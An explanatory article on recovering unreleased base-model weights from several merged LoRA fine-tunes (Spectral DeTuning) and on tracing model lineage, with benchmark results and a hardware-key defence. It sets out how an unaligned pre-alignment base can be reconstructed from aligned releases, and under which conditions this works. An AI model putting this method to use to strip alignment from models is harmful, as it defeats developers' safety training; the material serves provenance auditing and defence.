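# Recovering base models and model family trees from released weights

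## What fine-tuning leaves unchanged in a model's weights

A neural network, the kind of program behind current language and image models, computes its outputs from a large set of numbers called weights. Most developers start from an existing model rather than training weights from scratch. They train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning, and release the result. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so anyone who downloads both models can compare their weights and look for similarities.

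Researchers use the overlap to reconstruct unreleased models from their released fine-tuned versions and to work out which released models descend from which. Both uses depend on traces that ordinary training leaves behind, rather than on watermarks, which developers add deliberately.

### Weights and how training sets them

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by its matrices and passes a new list to the next layer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training, and a released model is a checkpoint that its developer has published. A language model with 7 billion weights is a download of about 15 gigabytes. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for checking model ancestry, describes the common safetensors file format, in which each file opens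 with a header that lists the name, shape, number format and position of every matrix. Someone who has two models of the same design can therefore pair up their matrices and subtract one matrix in each pair from the other, entry by entry.

Training begins with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps that reduce the model's error. In pre-training, the first and usually by far the longest stage, a language model learns to predict text from a very large general collection. Fine-tuning is the training that follows, and the model it starts from is called the base model. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on these later stages, sorts them into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers; in preference tuning, a learned judge scores its answers; and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program, such as a unit test, scores them.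 Alignment training is the part of fine-tuning that shapes conduct, such as following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. A base model from before that stage lacks those restraints, which is one reason a developer may release only its fine-tunes.

### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning turns a weight matrix W into W + ΔW, where ΔW is the accumulated change. Full fine-tuning puts no restriction on ΔW, so training can alter every entry of W. For large models this takes a lot of storage, because each fine-tuned model is as large as the original.

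Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which restricts the change to the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with r far smaller than d or k. W stays fixed throughout and training adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the fine-tune begins exactly at the base model. (In practice a constant also multiplies BA, but one can fold it into B.)

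LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. As *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) sets out, full fine-tuning of a matrix with m rows and n columns trains mn numbers, while LoRA trains only mr + rn, where r is the adapter's rank. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. An adapter with r = 16 has 16 × 4096 numbers in each of its two parts, about 131,000 in all, or 0.8% of the full count. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used r = 4 on some of the matrices and cut the file for each fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

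The letter r stands for rank, the number of linearly independent rows in a matrix. If every row of a table is a multiple of one row, that row and a column of multipliers are enough to rebuild the table, whatever its size, and its rank is 1. In a matrix of rank 16, every row is a mixture of the same 16 rows. In the product BA, A supplies the 16 rows and B supplies the amounts in which to mix them, so the rank of BA cannot exceed 16. The pre-trained matrix W, by contrast, typically has full rank, which is 4096 for a 4096 by 4096 matrix.

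Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to measure the rank of a weight change. It splits any matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered from largest to smallest by size, called the singular value. Keeping only the first 16 pieces gives the rank-16 approximation with the smallest total squared error. The number of nonzero singular values equals the rank. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) relies on this property in its analysis of LoRA training, where an adapter of rank r produces a change with at most r nonzero singular values. Rounding in stored files turns some zeros into very small values, so analysts count only the singular values above some threshold.

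A developer can publish A and B as a small separate file and leave users to download the base model themselves, or add BA to W and publish only the sum, which is then a merged adapter. Hu and colleagues recommend merging for deployment because the combined model runs no slower than the original. The developer can recover W at any time by subtracting BA. An outsider who has only a single merged matrix can't, because subtracting any rank-16 matrix gives another candidate for W, and there is no way to tell from the merged matrix which candidate is correct.

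If two merged fine-tunes share a base, subtracting one from the other cancels the base matrix W and leaves only the difference between their adapters. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) states that if the adapters have ranks r₁ and r₂, this difference has rank at most r₁ + r₂. For two rank-16 adapters on a 4096 by 4096 matrix, an SVD of the difference should show no more than 32 sizeable singular values out of 4096. The singular values would not drop off this way if the two models' weights were unrelated. Many adapters also leave part of the network unchanged. Hu and colleagues, for example, adapted only the attention matrices, and in such a fine-tune every other matrix is identical to the base model's.

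### What full fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning gives no comparable guarantee, but it can also leave many weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning and preference tuning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, kept 86% of its base model's weights after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

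These percentages depend partly on the number format. Most language models are now released in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer than three significant decimal digits. According to *The Path Not Taken* (2025), a stored weight changes at a training step only if the update is at least about half the gap between neighbouring representable numbers. For a weight near 0.02, that gap is about 0.00012, so rounding discards any update smaller than 0.00006. The paper concludes that rounding amplifies this pattern of unchanged weights but does not cause it. The percentages also depend on the tolerance used, since Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Such percentages are therefore comparable only between models stored in the same format and measured with the same tolerance.

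Even when fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, the changes are usually small. One measure of this is the cosine similarity between two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir put the similarity at 0.99 or above for the fine-tunes of a shared base that people typically combine into new models. By comparison, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B and an unrelated model of the same shape had a cosine similarity of 0.003.

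Full fine-tuning differs from LoRA mainly in the rank of the change it makes to the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated this rank for four models after reinforcement learning or preference tuning and found averages above 99% of the maximum, even though most individual weights had not changed. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) also found high-rank changes in full fine-tuning, though it measured only continued pre-training, and a low-rank solution might exist that training does not typically find. These findings do not refute the hypothesis that originally justified LoRA, which is that adaptation needs only a low-rank change. But for someone working from released weights, what matters is the change that training actually made. A method that relies on a low-rank difference will work on LoRA fine-tunes but not on models whose developers trained every weight.

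### Missing ancestors and present relatives

Base-weight recovery tries to reconstruct the numerical weights of a missing base model from several released fine-tunes of it. In 2024 Horwitz and two co-authors did this from a small number of LoRA fine-tunes, with a method called Spectral DeTuning. A second task starts from a collection of models that are all available, and involves deciding which of them are related and which came first. The analyst may then try to draw the whole family tree, as Horwitz and colleagues do with their method MoTHer.

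A child model is trained directly from the weights of another model, its parent, and siblings share a parent. A model family tree is a graph that starts at a base model and has an arrow from each parent to each of its children. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) has 147 models in five generations. Eighteen are direct children of the IBM model. Five of these are fine-tunes, and the rest are quantised copies, which hold the same weights at lower precision. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Usage varies, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) also applies the word "child" to quantised models, although quantising a model need not involve any training.

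A model merge combines the weights of two or more models, whereas merging an adapter adds its weights to the base model it was trained on. Because a model merge has more than one parent, a graph that contains one is not strictly a tree. Laufer and colleagues found that model merges are considerably rarer than other derivatives.

Two models are independent when they started from separate random weights, even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Learning from another model's outputs, called distillation, passes on behaviour but not weights, so comparing weights will not detect it.

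### How much parentage goes unrecorded

Identifying a model's parent matters because a base model's licence may restrict what others can do with its fine-tunes, and a developer who discovers a security flaw in a base model needs to know which later models to check. Analysing weights is useful for this because the records are poor. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models with downloadable weights, has a metadata field called base_model for recording the parent, but Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the field is optional and nobody verifies it. A model's architecture is not much help either, because unrelated models can share one. Horwitz and colleagues give the example of three image models, DINO, MAE and CLIP.

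Horwitz and colleagues also counted how many models lack a usable record of their origins. Of more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face, about 290,000 had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. The researchers had a language model read the other 510,000 cards, and about 35% of these gave no useful information about the model's origins. They report that over 60% of models lack heritage information, although their counts give a slightly lower share (about 470,000 of 800,000). Many of the remaining cards named only the model at the root of the tree, not the parent. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones identify the parent, which would be about one model in five at best.

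Newer counts are no higher. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a base_model tag on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site as of March 2026 and found usable base-model metadata for 25.8%. Popular models had it more often, but 54.3% of the top fifth by downloads still had none. Horwitz and colleagues counted free text on a model card, whereas the 2026 counts looked for tags, so the figures are not evidence of a decline. Some models have no parent to declare, but Lan and colleagues estimate that fine-tuned models made up 99.6% of the total by 2025, so models trained from scratch can account for very little of the missing metadata.

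A completed metadata field may still be wrong. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy metadata from other repositories, or edit it so that it no longer shows the true lineage. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's model card is also, on average, about half as long as its parent's. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) wanted reliable information on the derivation and other features of 2,875 much-downloaded models, so they paid trained annotators to collect it.

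Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, asked the people involved what stands in the way. They surveyed 50 producers, who publish models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who build software with them. Respondents could name several obstacles to tracing a model's lineage:

| Obstacle | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across platforms | 54.0% | 42.1% |
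| Creators did not document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping adaptations, hard to disentangle | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| No clear link from later models to earlier ones | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No agreed way of recording lineage | 34.0% | 27.4% |
| Names that follow no consistent scheme | 26.0% | 23.2% |

Incomplete documentation seems to result more from neglect than from secrecy. Nearly two-thirds of the producers who answered the question said time pressure was always or often a reason for it, while only about a tenth said the same of proprietary details of the base model. The sample is small, though, with 145 responses to about 2,500 invitations, and developers who had deliberately hidden a model's origins would have had little reason to reply. When respondents wanted to verify a base model, 60.0% of producers and 40.0% of consumers relied on the platform's tags and model cards.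 Only 24.0% of producers and 14.7% of consumers audited the model by hand or inspected its weights.

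## Reconstructing a base model from several low-rank fine-tunes

An outsider cannot recover the base from a single merged model, but having several merged models from the same base makes the problem much easier. Each released matrix is then the same unknown matrix plus a different low-rank change, and few candidates for the unknown matrix fit all the releases at once. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) introduces Spectral DeTuning, a method that uses this constraint to reconstruct the base weights. The paper's motivating example is a developer who pre-trains a model on unfiltered data, publishes only aligned fine-tunes, and assumes that nobody can recover the version before alignment.

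### What the method requires

The analyst needs the full merged weights of several fine-tunes. All of them must come from one base, and their developers must have used LoRA. The analyst does not need the base itself or the separate adapter matrices A and B. (An analyst who had A and B could simply subtract BA.)

The analyst also doesn't need training data or have to run the models. The calculations handle each weight matrix separately, so they can be split across many machines. Horwitz and colleagues report that a cluster of desktop graphics cards can process Mistral-7B in under five minutes. Computing power is therefore no obstacle, and a host can better judge exposure by how many sibling fine-tunes are public.

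The method is meant to recover the weights themselves. It succeeds only if the reconstructed matrices, taken over all the fine-tuned layers, are within a small distance of the true ones. Most attacks on aligned models instead try to restore behaviour that alignment suppressed, for example with a crafted prompt.

The analyst first compares the fine-tunes matrix by matrix. If a matrix is identical in all of them, the adapters did not change it, and the analyst can copy it into the reconstruction. Only the matrices that differ need further work. In the Mistral models that the researchers trained for their tests, these were the four attention matrices in each layer, 128 in all.

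### The objective and the alternating steps

Take one weight matrix, and call its version in the i-th fine-tune W'ᵢ. It equals the base matrix W plus a low-rank remainder Mᵢ, which is the merged adapter. Suppose for now that every adapter has the same known rank r. The method looks for the W and the M₁, …, Mₙ that make this total as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖W'ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², where each Mᵢ has rank at most r

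The squared double bars stand for the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so the total measures how far the candidate base plus the remainders are from the released weights. Without the limit on rank, any matrix could serve as W, because the remainders could make up the difference.

Finding W and all the remainders together is hard, but finding either one is easy when the other is fixed. If W is fixed, the best Mᵢ is the rank-r approximation of W'ᵢ − W, which an SVD provides. If the remainders are fixed, the best W is the average of the matrices W'ᵢ − Mᵢ. Spectral DeTuning alternates between the two:

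1. Set W to the average of all the fine-tuned matrices.
2. Subtract W from each fine-tuned matrix and keep the r largest pieces of the difference as that model's Mᵢ.
3. Subtract each Mᵢ from its own fine-tuned matrix, and average the results to get a new W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total stops falling.

Horwitz and colleagues implement the basic version in eight lines of Python. Each step solves its half of the problem exactly, so at a fixed rank the total error never increases from one round to the next.

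The average in step 1 is a poor reconstruction by itself. It equals the true base plus the average of the adapters, so it would be correct only if the adapters cancelled out. In the researchers' tests, it was only slightly closer to the base than a single fine-tune was. Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly the same objective in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*, where the aim was to train models that adapt easily to new tasks. They proved that when the adapters act in independent directions, the rank of the average's error is the sum of the adapters' ranks. Averaging more models therefore spreads the error over more directions without removing it.

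That spread also makes step 2 useful. Each adapter contributes only 1/n of its strength to the average of n models, so subtracting the average from a model leaves that model's own adapter at (n − 1)/n of its strength. The largest pieces of the difference therefore tend to come from the model's own adapter, and the smaller pieces, which step 2 throws away, tend to come from the other models' adapters.

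### A worked example

This example illustrates the procedure and is not an experiment from the paper. Let the unknown base be any 3 by 3 matrix B. Three developers fine-tune it. The first adds 3 to the first diagonal entry, the second adds 3 to the second, and the third adds 3 to the third. Each change has rank 1, so r = 1.

The average of the three models is B with 1 added to every diagonal entry, since each entry received 3 in one model out of three. Subtracting this average from the first model leaves 2, −1 and −1 on the diagonal, and the best rank-1 fit to this difference keeps only the 2. Subtracting that fit from the first model leaves its first entry 1 too high and its other entries equal to those of B. The same happens to the other two models, each in its own diagonal entry. Each diagonal entry is therefore 1 too high in one corrected matrix and correct in the other two, so averaging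 the three gives a new error of 1/3 in each diagonal entry.

| | Error on each diagonal entry | First model minus the current estimate | Kept by the rank-1 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the average | 1 | 2, −1, −1 | 2 |
| After one round | 1/3 | 8/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 8/3 |
| After two rounds | 1/9 | 26/9, −1/9, −1/9 | 26/9 |

Each further round divides the error by three. After ten rounds, the error is about 0.00002, and the rank-1 fits almost exactly match the three adapters.

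Without the third model, the first two no longer determine the base. B fits them perfectly, leaving a remainder of +3 in the first entry for the first model and +3 in the second entry for the second model. But B with 3 added to both entries fits equally well, leaving −3 in the second entry for the first model and −3 in the first entry for the second. All these remainders have rank 1, and the total is zero either way. The procedure starts exactly halfway between the two candidates, where the positive and negative pieces of each difference are the same size. Which base it moves towards, if either, depends on how the software breaks the tie.

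There are other solutions besides these two. For example, subtracting 1 from the first two diagonal entries of B and 2 from the two off-diagonal entries that link them also leaves a rank-1 remainder for each model. Block and colleagues give a similar two-task example in which the solutions, all perfect fits, form a hyperbola.

A third model rules out the alternatives. If the base were B plus 3 in the first two entries, the third model would need a remainder of −3, −3 and +3, which has rank 3. Block and colleagues proved the general result for three or more tasks: any perfect fit has the true base if the adapters act in linearly independent directions. The known difference between models 1 and 2 confines the fitted first adapter to the combined directions of true adapters 1 and 2. The difference between models 1 and 3 likewise confines it to the combined directions of true adapters 1 and 3.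 Only the directions of true adapter 1 meet both conditions. The theorem covers adapters of the symmetric form UUᵀ, but this argument also works for ordinary LoRA adapters if both their rows and their columns are independent.

Three models are thus enough, in principle, for the problem to have a single answer. Alternating steps are not guaranteed to find it, however, and Horwitz and colleagues used between 5 and 12 models in their main experiments. The search can stall at a point where the fit is imperfect but no small adjustment improves it. Block and colleagues constructed such points for three tasks, but found that ordinary runs of their own optimiser on small synthetic problems almost never ended at one.

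### Working out the adapter ranks

A developer who publishes only merged weights may not state the adapter's rank, and an analyst can't determine it from a single merged matrix. Horwitz and colleagues subtract the models in pairs and measure the rank of each difference, which is at most the sum of the two adapter ranks. They then find the smallest adapter ranks for which each pair adds up to at least the measured value. This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

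Suppose three adapters have ranks 8, 16 and 32, and act in independent directions. The pairwise differences between the models then have ranks 24, 40 and 48. Only one set of three numbers has those pairwise sums, so the analyst can recover all three ranks. With only the first two models, the analyst would know that the ranks sum to 24 but not what each rank is. To measure the rank of each difference, the researchers look for the point where one singular value is many times larger than the next. The procedure returned the correct ranks for all of the hundreds of adapter combinations they tested.

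Those tests used clean data. *LoWRA Bench* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024), the collection of models behind the experiments, supplies each base matrix and adapter separately, according to its dataset card, and the sample code adds them in 32-bit precision. Most released language models use a 16-bit format, and rounding to it adds a small error to nearly every entry. This error could make the drop in singular values harder to see if some parts of an adapter are very weak.

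An accurate rank matters because the objective doesn't single out the base if the limit is too high. If the analyst allows remainders of rank 2r when the adapters have rank r, any of the fine-tunes passes as the base. Its own remainder is zero, and every other model differs from it by a matrix of rank at most 2r, so the objective is zero. In the 3 by 3 example, allowing rank 2 would make the first fine-tune as good a candidate as B. If the limit is too low, part of each adapter ends up in the estimate of the base.

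### Why the allowed rank rises gradually

Horwitz and colleagues found that even with the correct rank, convergence could be slow and inaccurate when the rank was high. They therefore start by allowing each remainder a rank of only 1. The allowed rank doubles when the total has stopped improving for 15 steps, and halfway through the run it goes to its final value regardless. If the adapters have different ranks, each model gets its own schedule. They used this version on six public Stable Diffusion adapters with ranks from 8 to 100.

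A larger version of the example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose each of the three developers also adds 0.3 to a second diagonal entry that nobody else changes, so that each adapter has rank 2. When the estimate is the average of the three models, the first model differs from it by 2 in its own large entry, by 0.2 in its own small one, and by −1 in each of the other two models' large entries. A rank-2 fit keeps the 2 and one of the −1s, so it attributes part of another developer's adapter to the first model and misses the 0.2.

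A rank-1 fit keeps only the 2. After two rounds at rank 1, the error in the large entries has fallen from 1 to 1/9, which is less than 0.2. If the analyst then raises the allowed rank to 2, the second piece of the fit correctly matches the model's own small change.

In the Stable Diffusion test, over 95% of the layers reached a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or lower with the schedule, compared with fewer than 40% without it.

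### Finding a model from a different base

The method fails if one of the models has a different base, because the models then don't all share a single W. The pairwise subtractions used to estimate ranks also reveal this, because subtracting models with different bases leaves the difference between the bases, which normally has full rank. Horwitz and colleagues checked this by adding a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a group of fine-tunes of version 1.5. The original models differed from one another by low-rank matrices, but the added model differed from each of them by a full-rank matrix, so it was easy to identify and remove.

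The same comparison can sort a mixed collection of models, because models with low-rank differences between them belong in one group. But training every weight of a model would usually make its difference from its siblings full-rank too, so a full-rank difference is not evidence that two models are unrelated.

### Changes that every fine-tune shares

The objective cannot separate the pre-trained weights from a change that all the released models share, however many models are used. This is a deduction from the formula, not a result that the paper reports. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with weights W, aligns it in a single run that adds a change S, and releases only several LoRA variants of the aligned model. Each released matrix is then W + S + Mᵢ. Spectral DeTuning would return W + S instead of W, because W + S and the remainders Mᵢ fit the releases perfectly.

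No method could separate S from W using the same files, because a developer who had pre-trained a model with weights W + S and then trained the same adapters would have released exactly the same numbers. In the 3 by 3 example, adding 5 to the top right entry of all three fine-tunes would add 5 to that entry of the answer and change nothing else in the calculation. Whether S has low or full rank, it cancels when the analyst subtracts one model from another, so the estimated ranks describe only the adapters trained after the models branched. Matrices that the later adapters never changed are identical in every release, and the analyst copies them with S included.

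The method therefore reconstructs the last set of weights that all the models shared. These weights include any alignment done before the models branched, but alignment done separately for each model is removed with the rest of its adapter.

In their Mistral experiments, Horwitz and colleagues trained 15 models from Mistral-7B-v0.1, each on its own random 80% of a set of example conversations. Each model then went through its own round of direct preference optimisation, a form of preference tuning, on a random 80% of a second dataset. The models never shared an alignment stage, so the recovered weights were those of Mistral-7B-v0.1. Although any two models learned from largely the same examples, their adapters differed enough for the method to separate them from the base.

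For a host, the order in which a developer aligns and branches a model therefore matters as much as the number of releases. The danger arises when a developer starts several LoRA alignment runs from one unreleased base and publishes all the results. In early 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no family of foundation models made that way, although large developers were already publishing several variants of one model and using LoRA for alignment. A developer who aligns once and then branches exposes only the aligned version, unless enough fine-tunes that branched off before alignment are also public. Those fine-tunes form a separate group whose common ancestor is the unaligned model, so together they would expose its weights.

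An analyst cannot detect a shared change from the calculation alone. Without the true base for comparison, the analyst can judge progress only by the total that the method minimises. In the Stable Diffusion test, this total had a correlation of 0.994 with the real error, but the adapters in that test had nothing in common that could pass for part of the base. With a shared change, the total still falls to zero, and the reconstruction is still wrong by S if the analyst wanted W.

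Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024, but hoped that a change in training might make the number of fine-tunes needed impractically high. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) instead alters the weights before the model ships. It is designed for models on phones and similar devices, where an owner can read the stored files. The developer removes the largest components of each base matrix's SVD, four by default, and adds them to each adapter. The developer then splits off the largest components of the combined adapter as a key and keeps it in a protected part of the device's hardware. An authorised user gets the exact output of the fine-tuned model, while someone with only the stored files gets meaningless images from Stable Diffusion.

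Ahn and colleagues ran Spectral DeTuning on these stored files, and the error in the reconstructed base weights stayed high even with many adapters. A likely explanation is that every stored copy lacks almost the same component, so the weights they share are those of the reduced matrix. The paper does not interpret the result this way, but this is what the method's objective predicts.

The defence has a narrow range of use because it can't protect a merged model that anyone can download and run, which must contain the missing pieces. Others can also recover much of the model's ability without the exact weights. When Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned the reduced Stable Diffusion model on 100,000 samples, its score for matching images to captions rose from 0.118 to 0.231, against 0.267 for the original. This recovered about three-quarters of the lost score, though they describe the result as far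 below the original performance.

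## Judging whether a release exposes its base model

How much a set of releases reveals about its base model depends mainly on the number of public fine-tunes and the rank of their adapters. Most of the evidence comes from tests of Spectral DeTuning that Horwitz and colleagues published in 2024. They used base models that were already public because they needed the true weights to measure reconstruction error.

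### The 2024 experiments

The benchmark contains four groups of 15 LoRA fine-tunes. One group comes from a Vision Transformer (ViT), an image classifier, with each member fine-tuned on a different small task, such as recognising flowers or counting objects. Another comes from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and uses adapters the researchers downloaded from Civitai, a public marketplace where users share adapters for particular visual styles. The other two come from the language model Mistral-7B, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after preference tuning. For each test, the researchers ran the method on a few fine-tunes drawn at random from one group. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

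"Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models" compares Spectral DeTuning with two simpler estimates of the base model: a single fine-tune and the average of all the sampled fine-tunes. The scores below are base-10 logarithms of the squared error in the weights, so a drop of 1 means the squared error is ten times smaller.

| Models | Fine-tunes used | Single fine-tune | Average | Spectral DeTuning |
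|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, preference-tuned | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The researchers calculate the score by averaging the base-10 logarithm of each reconstructed matrix's mean squared error. A score of −16 means a typical squared error of 10⁻¹⁶, so a typical weight is wrong by about 10⁻⁸. For a weight of 0.02, that is one part in two million. The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.02 is about 12,000 times larger than this error. If the developer stored the base in bfloat16, rounding the reconstructed matrix to that format would therefore restore the original weights exactly, except for a few very close to zero.

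An average of logarithms can hide a few matrices that the method failed to recover. In one Stable Diffusion run that Horwitz and colleagues describe, the score was −17.6, against −7.4 for simple averaging, a gap of ten orders of magnitude. But the plain mean squared error was only about 45 times smaller than with averaging, because a handful of poorly recovered matrices accounted for nearly all of the remaining error. A 45-fold reduction would also result if about 2% of the matrices were no better than with averaging and the rest were perfect. The researchers prefer the logarithmic score because it reflects how well the method recovered most matrices. An auditor should also check the error of each matrix.

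### Whether the recovered models behave like the base

A small error in the recovered weights matters only if the recovered model behaves like the base model, so the researchers also compared the two models' behaviour. For ViT, they compared internal activations on 5,000 images. For Stable Diffusion, they generated images from 100 captions and measured how different the images looked with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is 0 for identical images. For Mistral, they generated short answers to 100 prompts and compared their meaning using a logarithmic distance between numerical summaries of the texts. They fixed the random seed so that identical weights would produce identical answers.

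| Models | Single fine-tune | Average | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, activation distance | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, LPIPS | 0.514 | 0.482 | 0.009 |
| Mistral-7B supervised, log text distance | −0.99 | −1.01 | −9.32 |
| Mistral-7B preference-tuned, log text distance | −3.06 | −3.46 | −14.71 |

Five fine-tunes were enough to restore the base's behaviour almost completely for ViT and Stable Diffusion. Results for the supervised Mistral models varied more, even with 12 fine-tunes. The mean was −9.3 with a standard deviation of 6.9, so the answers matched closely in some cases and much less well in others.

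Weight-error scores are not comparable across models. The preference-tuned Mistral models had the lowest error of all, yet Horwitz and colleagues needed eight of them to recover a model whose text matched the base's. A single fine-tune scores −9.9 on its own because preference tuning changed the weights so little. A host can judge a reconstruction by comparing its score with that of a single fine-tune from the same family.

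The averages also give a rough idea of how much the adapters have in common. If the adapters were unrelated, averaging n of them would cut the squared error about n-fold. Averaging five ViT or five Stable Diffusion models cut it about fourfold, close to the fivefold reduction expected for unrelated adapters. Averaging 12 supervised Mistral models also cut it only about fourfold, so those adapters must overlap considerably. The overlap is unsurprising because they were trained on largely the same conversations, and it may be why the researchers used more models for this group.

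The results for the preference-tuned models are harder to interpret. Each is supposed to be a supervised model trained further, yet they are closer to the base than the supervised models are. Averaging eight of them also cut the error about sevenfold, as if their adapters had little in common. Both results would make sense if the test files contained only the second-stage adapter, added directly to the original base. The experiment would then show recovery from preference-tuned adapters but not from models that merged both stages, whose total change could have twice the rank.

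### How rank affects recovery

Higher ranks make recovery harder. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned ViT at four ranks and reported the weight error in two tables:

| Adapter rank | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −15.64 | −15.82 |
| 12 | −15.55 | −15.77 |
| 16 | −13.48 | −15.26 |
| 32 | −4.82 | −9.64 |

Both tables are captioned "Using 5 LoRAs", although every figure differs. The second caption is probably a mistake, and that table's figures probably come from more adapters, since adding models generally improves recovery. The accompanying text doesn't say how many. The main ViT experiment, with five adapters of rank 16, scored −15.9, which is closer to the second table than to the first. Results vary between random draws, so this score doesn't show which caption is wrong, but it is a reason not to read an exact limit from either table.

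At rank 32 in the first table, the method recovered essentially nothing. Its score of −4.8 is about what a single fine-tune scored in the main experiment. The −9.6 in the second table is better than averaging but far from exact recovery. The method may have partly recovered every matrix, or recovered some almost perfectly and others not at all.

A host can't assume that rank 32 is safe, because five Stable Diffusion adapters of that rank were enough to recover their base with a score of −17.8, and recovery also worked on Mistral adapters of rank 64. On ViT, the search most likely failed, perhaps because it stopped after a few hundred steps. The released weights probably contained enough information, since three models are enough in principle when the adapters are independent. ViT's attention matrices have 768 rows and columns, and five rank-32 adapters can occupy at most 160 independent directions,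 so the adapters had plenty of room to differ. A longer run or a better algorithm might succeed with the same files. Horwitz and colleagues expect later methods to need fewer models.

Mixing ranks does not prevent recovery either. The weight error for the six Stable Diffusion adapters of ranks 8 to 100 was −14.5, compared with −7.0 for averaging. The researchers call the loss of performance minor. The images were somewhat worse than in the main experiment, with an LPIPS of 0.073 instead of 0.009, but averaging the same six models gave 0.307.

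### What the experiments leave open

The Spectral DeTuning experiments only simulate an exposure, because every base in the benchmark was already public. The Civitai test is realistic in that other people had made the adapters for their own purposes. But Civitai users share adapters as separate files, and Horwitz and colleagues merged them into Stable Diffusion 1.5 themselves. A real exposure would require several public fine-tunes of an unreleased base, with their adapters merged in, and the researchers knew of no such release in 2024.

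They did not recover a base from fully fine-tuned models, whose developers had trained every weight, and they describe this as probably the hardest case. The demonstrated attack therefore does not cover full fine-tuning, though nobody has shown that recovery is impossible.

The benchmark also adds adapters in 32-bit precision, while most language models are released in 16 bits. For weights near 0.02, rounding to bfloat16 causes a typical squared error of about 10⁻⁹, or −9 on the logarithmic scale. This is as large as the total change in some of the Mistral fine-tunes, so an analyst working from 16-bit files could not count on matching the benchmark's scores. But rounding may also help the analyst. Where an adapter changes a weight by less than half the gap to the next 16-bit value, rounding restores the base's stored value. If most siblings share a value for that weight, it is probably the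 base's, so developers can't rely on 16-bit storage to protect the base model.

There has been little follow-up research. When Ahn and colleagues published their defence, LoREnc, in May 2026, they still treated Spectral DeTuning as the state of the art in weight recovery, so it seems no stronger attack had been published in the two years between. LoREnc strips the largest components from the base. In their tests, two simpler schemes failed to stop recovery, one with a random key and one with a key taken only from the adapter. This is probably because each stored copy under both schemes was still the original base plus a low-rank remainder, which Spectral DeTuning can separate.

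Removing four components from each matrix with LoREnc added less than 1% to Stable Diffusion's running time on a phone. Removing four was not enough to protect Sana-0.6B, a more compact image model, whose output still showed recognisable dogs and aeroplanes until the researchers removed 16. Removing 16 from Stable Diffusion raised its running time by 19%. Ahn and colleagues present these results as evidence of practical resistance to known attacks, not as proof that recovery is impossible, and they assume that the key never leaks.

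### Recovering weights and recovering behaviour

A model can behave like its base without having the base's weights. In August 2025 the researcher Jack Morris released gpt-oss-20b-base, a modified version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published only after training it to reason and follow instructions. Morris trained a small adapter that made the model continue ordinary text, as a base model does, and merged the adapter into the model's weights. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025), he said he had recovered the base's distribution (the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations of a text) "with some error" and did not claim to have recovered its weights.

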